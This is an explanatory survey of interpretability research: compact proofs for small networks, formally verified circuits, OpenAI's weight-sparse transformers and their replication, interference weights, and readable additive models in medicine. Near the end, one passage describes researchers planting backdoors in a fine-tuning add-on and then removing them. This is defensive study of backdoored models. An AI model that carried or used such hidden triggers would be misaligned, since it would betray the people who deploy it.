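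This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half of the networks got a guarantee close to 100% and most of the others got 0%. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not follow the explanation. Some, for example, lacked combinations of points that it requires. Among the 55% of networks without such deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

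The proofs therefore failed because of gaps in the explanation, since the networks themselves made no errors. A safety reviewer who rejected every network with a guarantee of 0% would have rejected dozens of perfectly accurate ones.

An earlier explanation, by Stander and colleagues, gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence against the explanation, because turning an explanation into a program takes judgement, and they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. But a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, which ablations and similar interventions may not provide. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked in the proposed way, the results still pointed in the same direction.

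### Modular addition with a ReLU layer

The network that picks the largest number has no ReLU layer, which makes it easier to analyze. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a layer of 512 ReLU neurons in networks that add numbers modulo 59. These networks use the Pizza method, which averages two points on a circle and doubles the angle. Earlier researchers had run the ReLU layer on every input and confirmed that it does the doubling, but they had not explained how.

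Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, much as someone might estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. It has its own angle φ, responds when the averaged point lines up with that angle, and then favours answers at about twice the angle. If s is half the sum of the two numbers' angles and t is the angle of a possible answer, the neurons together approximate

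∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

over the full circle. The result is largest when t equals 2s, which is the right answer.

A program can use this to prove a limit on the layer's error without running the layer on any input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a narrow rectangle cannot be far from the curve. For the main network's four frequencies, the program proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size on the error from the nonlinear part of the ReLU. The true error is 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose largely because they use the worst-case error for every rectangle, whereas in the network, rectangles that are too high partly cancel out those that are too low.

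Yip and colleagues trained 151 copies of the network, and 100 matched the pattern closely enough for them to calculate error bounds. A bound below 100% is informative because a layer that produced nothing would be off by 100%. But the bound covers only one layer and does not guarantee any level of accuracy for the network. A computer can check all 3,481 possible pairs almost immediately, and the networks are right on every one.

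The analysis found a mechanism that earlier work had missed. Most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. This signal supports the right answer when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method is weak.

### A first attempt on a language model

In all three studies, people had to work out a proof for one particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this work and tests parts of the method on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a second network trained to represent the activity of several layers with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

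The proof follows the error in this description through the model:

new error ≤ K × old error + error added by this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 and each layer added an error of 0.1, the total error would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four.

Much of the added error comes from interactions between features. If one feature contributes +3 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron returns 1. Treating the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. To avoid working through every combination, the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for 30% of the total signal on average. Training with a penalty on the other features raised its share to 80% but made the crosscoder's description of the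 model about 20% less accurate.

The resulting bounds are informative for a single ReLU-type layer but not for the whole model, and the paper says the procedure is "not yet practically applicable to large models". *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) favours compact proofs for judging explanations, but it also calls scaling these proofs to much larger models an open problem. Jaburi had also worked on the proofs for group operations.

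### Circuits with guarantees

Verification can also check an explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a general verification program to prove that a circuit behaves like the network it came from. Researchers usually test this on a sample of inputs, which can miss cases where the circuit and the network disagree.

In the two-neuron network from the first section, a circuit made of neuron A alone matches the full network on rising pairs of positive numbers. It therefore matches the full network around the input (1, 2) as long as each number changes by no more than 0.4. If each can change by 0.6, the input could become (1.6, 1.4), where the full network outputs −0.2 and +0.2 and the circuit outputs 0 and 0. Falling pairs like this make up only 1.4% of the inputs within 0.6, so 50 random samples would miss them about half the time. A verifier would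 either find a mismatch or prove that there were none.

To check this for a larger network, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, but only if the verifier proves that what remains still matches the original network.

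They tested this on small image classifiers like those used in verification competitions. For handwritten digits, the components were single neurons, and for the other three datasets they were filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof. "Robust" means that the circuit matches the network for every small change to the given images.

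| Images | Sampling: robust circuits | Sampling: size, time | Proof: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 parts, 0.2 s | 19.2 parts, 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 parts, 0.3 s | 15.8 parts, 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 parts, 0.1 s | 29.6 parts, 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 parts, 0.01 s | 6.8 parts, 180 s |

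All the circuits found by proof are robust, because the method accepts no others. Sampling failed surprisingly often, even though the circuits that passed the proof needed only a few more parts.

Hadad and colleagues also address a weakness of ablation. Setting the removed components to zero or to an average is arbitrary, and a circuit might work only with the values chosen. Their second guarantee covers every combination of values the removed components could take as the input varies over a stated region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary ablation met this standard.

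A circuit can pass these tests and still contain parts it does not need. In one of the paper's examples, a circuit combines three signals, two of which always cancel each other out. Removing either of those two alone breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps both. The researchers proved that this cannot happen if adding parts to a matching circuit never spoils the match. They also identified conditions under which combining their two guarantees ensures that added parts never spoil it.

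A circuit can also be unreliable because a slightly different set of examples may lead to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this by repeating the search with randomly chosen examples deleted, and it leaves components undecided when their status is too uncertain. It can then guarantee that the circuit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the examples.

None of these guarantees shows that the network is right. If a network misreads a stop sign, a circuit that matches it will misread the sign too. A matching circuit could still help with a safety proof. If the circuit always scored "stop" at least 2 points above every other sign, and no score differed from the network's by more than 0.5, the network would also score "stop" at least 1 point above every other sign. But to prove the match, a verifier still has to analyze the whole network together with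 the circuit. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot do this for the most advanced models.

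## Language models trained to have few connections

Nearly all the weights in an ordinary trained network are nonzero, and nobody can dismiss the small ones without checking their combined effect. This was a difficulty for both the proofs and the circuits in the last section. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, so most of the connections don't exist (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Some of their circuits are small enough to draw in full, and one of them revealed a fault that ordinary models share.

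### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and they learned to predict Python code. They process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each neuron in the sparse models reads from and writes to only a few channels, while a neuron in a dense model uses nearly all of them.

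Training repeats two steps:

1. Adjust the weights to reduce the prediction error, as in ordinary training.
2. In each matrix, keep the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

If a step leaves five weights at 0.9, −0.7, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, and the quota is two, 0.9 and −0.7 are kept and the rest are set to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough to replace another. The quota starts at the full number of weights and usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues also limited activity, allowing only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero.

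The sparse models have one dense component, a table that records how strongly each token predicts each possible next token. The table is easy to read, and it means the few remaining weights don't have to store common token pairs.

Scarce connections are the reason to expect readable circuits. Spreading one concept over many neurons uses up weights the model needs elsewhere, so training favours giving each concept its own neuron or channel.

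### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two. In a third, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the program earlier defined the variable as a set or as text.

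For each task, a program searches for the smallest circuit that can still do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. Every node gets a switch. When a switch is off, the program holds the node at its average value over the training text, a method called mean ablation. The program then adjusts all the switches together to reduce the sum of two things, the error on the task and a penalty for each node that stays on. (An on/off switch gives the program no slope to follow, so it substitutes a smooth curve when working out the adjustments.)

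The usual target was a loss of 0.15. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right token, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

For any given performance target, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed the circuit and left everything else in place, the model did badly on the task. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making it wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, shrank its circuits and improved its predictions.

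### Closing a quotation

The circuit that closes quoted text has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python code such as `print("hello`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening token. One, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
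2. A later attention head finds the opening token. An attention head scores each earlier position by multiplying a number from that position, the key, by a number from the current position, the query. Here the query is practically constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the opening quotation mark gets the highest score.
3. The head copies the quote type from that position to the current one.
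4. A positive value makes the model predict `")` and a negative value makes it predict `')`.

Suppose the opening quotation mark scores 6 and three later tokens each score 0. The mark then gets about 99% of the attention. If the quote type is encoded as +1 or −1, the head copies about +0.99 or −0.99, so the words in between hardly affect the result.

The four-step description is slightly simplified because it leaves out the small effect of variation in the query. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026. Removing the head's output altogether raised it by 0.000147.

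The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit for closing quotations have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes kept the same meaning on all the training text, but others did not. Even in a model trained to have few connections, a complete account of how it closes quotations does not fully explain what those parts do.

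### A fault predicted from the circuit

The bracket-counting circuit is more important for safety, because reading it led to predictions about when the model would fail. The model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list, one inside another, with `]]`. It does this in three steps:

1. An attention channel detects opening brackets.
2. A head gives equal attention to every token so far and averages the detector's values. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.
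3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. Above the threshold, the model predicts `]]`.

The model's weakness is that it averages the detector's values instead of counting opening brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.075. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 2/20 = 0.10, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages 2/40 = 0.05, so the model would probably mistake it for a flat one. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would raise the average at 20 tokens to 2/20 = 0.10, so the model would probably mistake the flat list for a nested one.

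Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the whole model, and both attacks worked. In the long lists, the errors varied with the strength of the depth signal, as the explanation implied. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, although nobody had traced a circuit in those.

In this successful safety check, the researchers read a mechanism, deduced which inputs would break it, and confirmed the fault in the network that people would use. This confirmation matters because a prediction that held only in the extracted circuit might have reflected a flaw in the extraction. The result in dense models suggests that readable networks could also help researchers find faults that less readable ones may share.

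A tester who tried long lists would probably have found the same fault, but the researchers learned from the circuit where to look and why the model failed. The circuit did not guarantee that the model is right on every short list or that it has no other fault with brackets.

The circuit also took manual work. Its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but Gao and colleagues produced it partly by removing components that seemed redundant and strengthening others to compensate. They warn that doing this carelessly can hide superposition. The six channels in their account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components they left out add another 1,217. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, so someone first has to suspect that bracket-counting is worth examining.

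Researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. The third circuit, which they explained only partially, tracks whether a variable is a set or text. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it. When the name appears again, a second head finds the copy and retrieves the type.

### The cost, and what nobody has read

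Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fastest circuits on a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up the blocks. The fast circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's H100, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially built hardware could not close the gap, because it would need extra space for wiring that connects any number to any other.

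Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists both problems. Gao and colleagues do not expect to train frontier models this way, but hope to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation are still uninterpreted. In a comment on leogao's announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Researchers have fully traced some circuits in these models, but the models are not fully interpretable by the standard of the two-neuron network.

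### Circuits that the model may not use

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship program repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the basic result. On two of three language tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, and on the third only some sparse models did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not always show what the full model was doing.

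The replication first tested the search on a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita sings" and has to continue with "she". The nonsense version used the same phrases but required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, a small and accurate circuit is weak evidence that a model has a mechanism if the same search can also find one for a behaviour that makes no sense.

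Some nodes also behaved differently in the cut-out circuit than in the full model. One node was negative for female names in the circuit and positive for male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after the rest of the network was removed. In the pronoun task, an attention head that normally attends to the earlier name spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit could still do the task because it had kept only channels that respond strongly to names.

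The last test checked whether circuits fail where the model fails. In a phrase like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The search used only phrases in which the two names had opposite genders, so two rules would work equally well:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

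Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the full model was right on 81% of such phrases. The replication ran the search from 100 different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits followed only the second rule and almost always failed on names of the same gender. Testing the two-neuron network only on rising pairs misleads in the same way. A reviewer who trusted one of the circuits that follow only the second rule would have reported a fault the model does not have, and could just as easily have missed a real one.

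*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites the replication as a warning against judging circuits only by their size and loss. The problem lies in the search for circuits, so the replication does not show that sparse training is a mistake. It also does not refute the two bracket predictions, which Gao and colleagues checked on the full model.

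### Harder tests for a circuit

The replication mostly used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The researcher later acknowledged that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had defended mean ablation by arguing that pushing a network into an unnatural state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for randomly chosen nodes, but it may not hold here because the search doesn't choose nodes at random.

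Suppose four parts of a network add +4, −5, +1 and −3 to an answer's score. The total is −3, so the network rejects the answer. If a search keeps only the first and third parts, the total becomes +5, and the remaining circuit chooses the answer that the full network rejects. In a network with thousands of nodes, the search has a great many combinations to exploit.

Normalization, which rescales the channel values to a standard overall size before the final prediction, creates another loophole. Removing most of the network shrinks these values, so normalization amplifies whatever is left, and a few weak signals can produce a confident answer. When the replication fixed the scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They then did better on names of the same gender in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

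Gao and colleagues would prefer a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them must not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, setting that node to any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect performance either. Their circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks, and in early experiments the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

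A related remedy is to remove different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts. In the example with four parts, removing only the −3 leaves a total of 0, and removing nothing leaves −3. Both totals differ from the circuit's answer of +5, which shows that the other parts matter. The subsets can be random, as in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). Alternatively, a second optimization procedure, called an adversary, can search for the subset whose removal does the most damage. Without limits, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in individual inputs. One solution is to make it choose a single subset for a whole batch of inputs.

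*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies adversarial ablation to a language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits 28 million of them into simple components and requires the model to keep its behaviour when an adversary removes components that supposedly don't matter for a given input. Its developers found the adversary important for identifying which components the model actually used, which they said "casts some doubt" on most other methods of finding circuits. One commenter worried that the method favours components that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits behind deception might be active on many.

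Hadad and colleagues went further by proving a guarantee that covers every combination of removed values, but only for small image classifiers. For language models, researchers still have to choose a test, and the choice affects the answer. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes this point even about basic claims, such as whether two versions of a model share a circuit.

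### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also avoid the problem by skipping the search for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked when each weight matters across the full range of a model's training text. Their program sets one weight to zero, finds the places where the predictions change most, and shows them to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions to pick out such places. For example, one function for a weight in OpenAI's model checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

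The program then tests each description by restoring the weight only at the positions where the description applies. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight only at those positions brings the loss to 2.001, it recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions brings the loss to 2.009, that recovers 10%. To pass, a description must recover at least 75% of the effect where it applies, and restoring the weight elsewhere must recover at most 25%. The description also can't apply to more than half of all positions, since one that always applied would recover the full effect without explaining anything.

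Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested OpenAI's sparse model, the sparse and dense story models from the February replication, and the ordinary dense model Pythia-70m. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights whose descriptions passed when tested on new text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
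| Story model, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test widens the gap between sparse and dense models, because many descriptions of dense weights had passed by luck. This supports the case for sparse training without relying on the disputed search. The absolute rates are less certain, since changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved them by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The abstract of the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the column for the more lenient test.

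Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some may have a role that the functions could not express, since most functions depended on only one token or its neighbours. None of the functions tracked a state such as "inside an open quotation", which is the kind of information the quote circuit carries. A description that passes also explains only when a weight matters, not what it does there. The researchers sampled only weights in the ordinary neuron layers, and they had to test OpenAI's model on a public collection of Python code because its training data is private.

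In one case, researchers examined all nine input weights of a neuron that responds to numbers and found that different weights respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. Labelling the neuron a "digit detector" would have been correct but would have missed this difference between the weights.

### Interference weights

Dense models also contain connections that serve no purpose, which Turner and colleagues call interference weights. They are a side effect of superposition. With only two channels, for example, three concepts can point in directions 120 degrees apart, but no two are at right angles. A neuron that reads the first concept therefore also picks up −0.5 times each of the others, even if the concepts are unrelated. Someone reading the weights would see these connections, although training never favoured them for their own sake.

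To find real examples, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. A second network learned to pick out patterns, called features, in the layer's activity. The researchers then calculated the direct connections between the transformer's tokens, positions, features and predictions, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other connections outweigh this one. An inspector who checked the largest weights first would therefore start with a connection that never improves predictions.

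Turner and colleagues therefore measured each connection in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while connections with large weights could be helpful, harmful or nearly irrelevant. In one feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive weights came from a token's position in the text, but they explained little because a second path through the attention heads almost cancelled them.

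Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 but still left about 100 million in a one-layer model. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped at least slightly on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the benefit, but finding those weights takes a great deal of computation even in this tiny model. They conclude that deleting interference will not make the model readable unless someone first finds a better way to divide it into parts.

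Sparse training avoids the problem by leaving the model with few connections. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, though at "a terrible cost" in training.

### Sparse circuits from dense models

Several groups have tried to get readable circuits without that drawback. Gao and colleagues' own attempt trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Small components called bridges convert the activity of one model into that of the other before each attention and neuron layer. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also runs hybrids, in which one model computes the first layers and the other computes the rest, to check that their predictions still match the dense model's.

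Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by using them to carry a change from the sparse model to the dense one. They gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit, which made a line of code look as if it should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Bridges still require someone to train a sparse model, so they suggest limiting that model to a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusals.

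*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model and rewrites each matrix as the product of two sparse ones. For example, a matrix that adds up 1,000 inputs and sends the total to each of 1,000 outputs has a million nonzero weights. Two matrices can do the same with 2,000, by connecting every input to one intermediate unit and that unit to every output. Real matrices are less regular, so the product only approximates them.

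Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small in this way. The accumulated errors gave a loss of 3.90, but retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, and the sparse training used 2.88 billion, about 140 times as many. On two of four tasks, the circuits from both methods were about equally compact. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit barely harmed its performance, but removing the decomposed model's circuit did harm performance, as it did on the first two tasks.

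The method's main drawback is that the rewritten model is much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models. It keeps about a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices, whereas only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also judged circuits mainly by mean ablation, so the same doubts about faithfulness apply.

Another option is to limit how many neurons are active and leave the weights dense. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small story-writing model in which at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can fire at once. A language model given a description of a neuron predicted with 87% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave its prediction,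 and the median was 12 neurons. However, each of these sets of neurons explains a single prediction, whereas the quote circuit covers a whole task.

Deleting weights after ordinary training may not be enough to make a network interpretable. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines a vision transformer pruned this way and finds that its weights became more modular but its computation did not.

The method closest to a practical safety check applies to fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model to a new purpose. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) puts everything the model learns during fine-tuning into a sparse add-on. The researchers planted backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) in the add-on, then looked for the circuits responsible and removed them. When the add-on covered several layers, this undid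 the backdoor and left a model close to one that had never had it. When it covered only one layer, removing the circuit from the two smaller models usually erased much of the legitimate fine-tuning as well. Because the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, they knew in advance that there was one to find.

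## Networks whose parts have assigned meanings, and their record in medicine and driving

With sparse training, a network learns its own concepts, and people then have to identify them. Designers can instead assign meanings in advance by giving each input, named concept or stored example its own part of the network, which makes at least part of the network readable from the start. These designs already have a record in medicine and driving. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a well-known advocate of them.

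### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they are separate models that imitate the original. The imitation can't be perfect, since an explanation that matched the original everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and users don't know which cases those are.

A simple model fitted to another model's outputs can also match them using different information. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all. A simple model probably can't reproduce the way COMPAS combines a person's other details, so race may have helped to predict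 the scores because it is correlated with age and criminal history.

None of this would count for much if opaque models were far more accurate. Rudin calls that a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models, noticing problems in the data and fixing them. And in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about a person, was no more accurate than a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for:

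- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

A form with 130 entries also invites mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin therefore suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of the rule would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

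Some of the objections are commercial, since a company can't easily charge for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin sees no solution to that except policy. Some critics worry that people will game a published score, and she answers that a well-designed score should be hard to raise without real improvement. She also concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build.

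The philosopher Alex John London raised a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it was effective. London would require the same kind of evidence for an algorithm, and would not give up accuracy to get an explanation. Rudin's proposed rule is compatible with this, since it applies only where an interpretable model is just as good. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often interpretable models are as good as black-box ones.

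The remaining question is what a good test result proves. Zech and colleagues found that their x-ray network was picking up the word "portable" on images, which identifies the type of machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin argues that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, but Zech and colleagues noticed it in an ordinary opaque network.

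### Additive networks and their accuracy

An additive model applies a separate curve to each input and adds the results, which makes some proofs about the model much faster. If the model predicts a probability p, the sum is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

In an invented model of deaths from pneumonia, the constant term is −2.2 and one patient's age adds 0.9. The total is −1.3, which corresponds to a 21% risk of death. If the patient also has asthma, the model subtracts 0.3, which lowers the total to −1.6 and the risk to 17%. No other input can change the asthma term, so a doctor who reads it once knows what it adds to any patient's total.

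In a neural additive model, the hidden neurons behind each curve have no particular meaning. This hardly matters, because those neurons depend on a single input and the curve shows their combined effect on the prediction at each value of that input. The curve can't show why the data gave it that shape.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently more accurate. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, but that advantage shrank over the years.

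This is weaker evidence about modern networks than it sounds, because Doohan and colleagues put every network with 150 or more parameters in the largest of their three size classes, and their largest class of datasets starts at 2,800 rows. Differences between papers accounted for most of the variation that their statistical model couldn't otherwise explain, so researchers' choices may have mattered more than the type of model.

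Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, are opaque models that generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model on a benchmark of 300 datasets that includes boosted trees. The additive model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods for predicting both numbers and categories.

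Their model also has a term for every pair of inputs, so it isn't purely additive. A version without these terms did worse on all the datasets they tried. Terms for three inputs took a great deal of computation and brought no clear improvement in early experiments. The lack of improvement fits most of the evidence on tabular data, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* warns that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many inputs.

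Including pairs of inputs makes the model harder to read, because each pair needs a surface instead of a curve, and 30 inputs form 435 pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned by popular methods are so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as models without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs. A design that counts as transparent may therefore need further limits before an expert can audit it, and those limits can reduce accuracy somewhat.

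Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how models cope with unfamiliar inputs. For each of 40 datasets, they cut a connected region out of the middle of the training data and tested the models on that region. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program. This is encouraging for deploying models on new kinds of cases, if the old relationships still hold there. The experiment did not include relationships that break once people act on the model's predictions, which was the danger in the best-known medical case.

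### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Their most accurate model was a neural network. It had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

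Another program, trained on the same data, produced readable if-then rules. According to one of them, asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real because hospitals typically sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered their death rate. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and they had no way of knowing what else it had learned.

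Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to these data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with an additive model that included some pairs of inputs. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is an opaque combination of many decision trees. In this case, the readable model predicted no worse than the opaque one. The asthma term was visible, and it lowered the predicted risk. A history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, possibly because such patients get care sooner.

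An additive model is easy to repair because an expert can set the asthma term to zero without changing the other terms. Retraining the model without the asthma column would be less reliable, since related inputs, such as other lung conditions, could take over part of the effect. Doctors need to know the risk to an asthma patient who does not get intensive care, but neither repair provides it. The data contain few such patients, so inspecting the model cannot reveal that risk.

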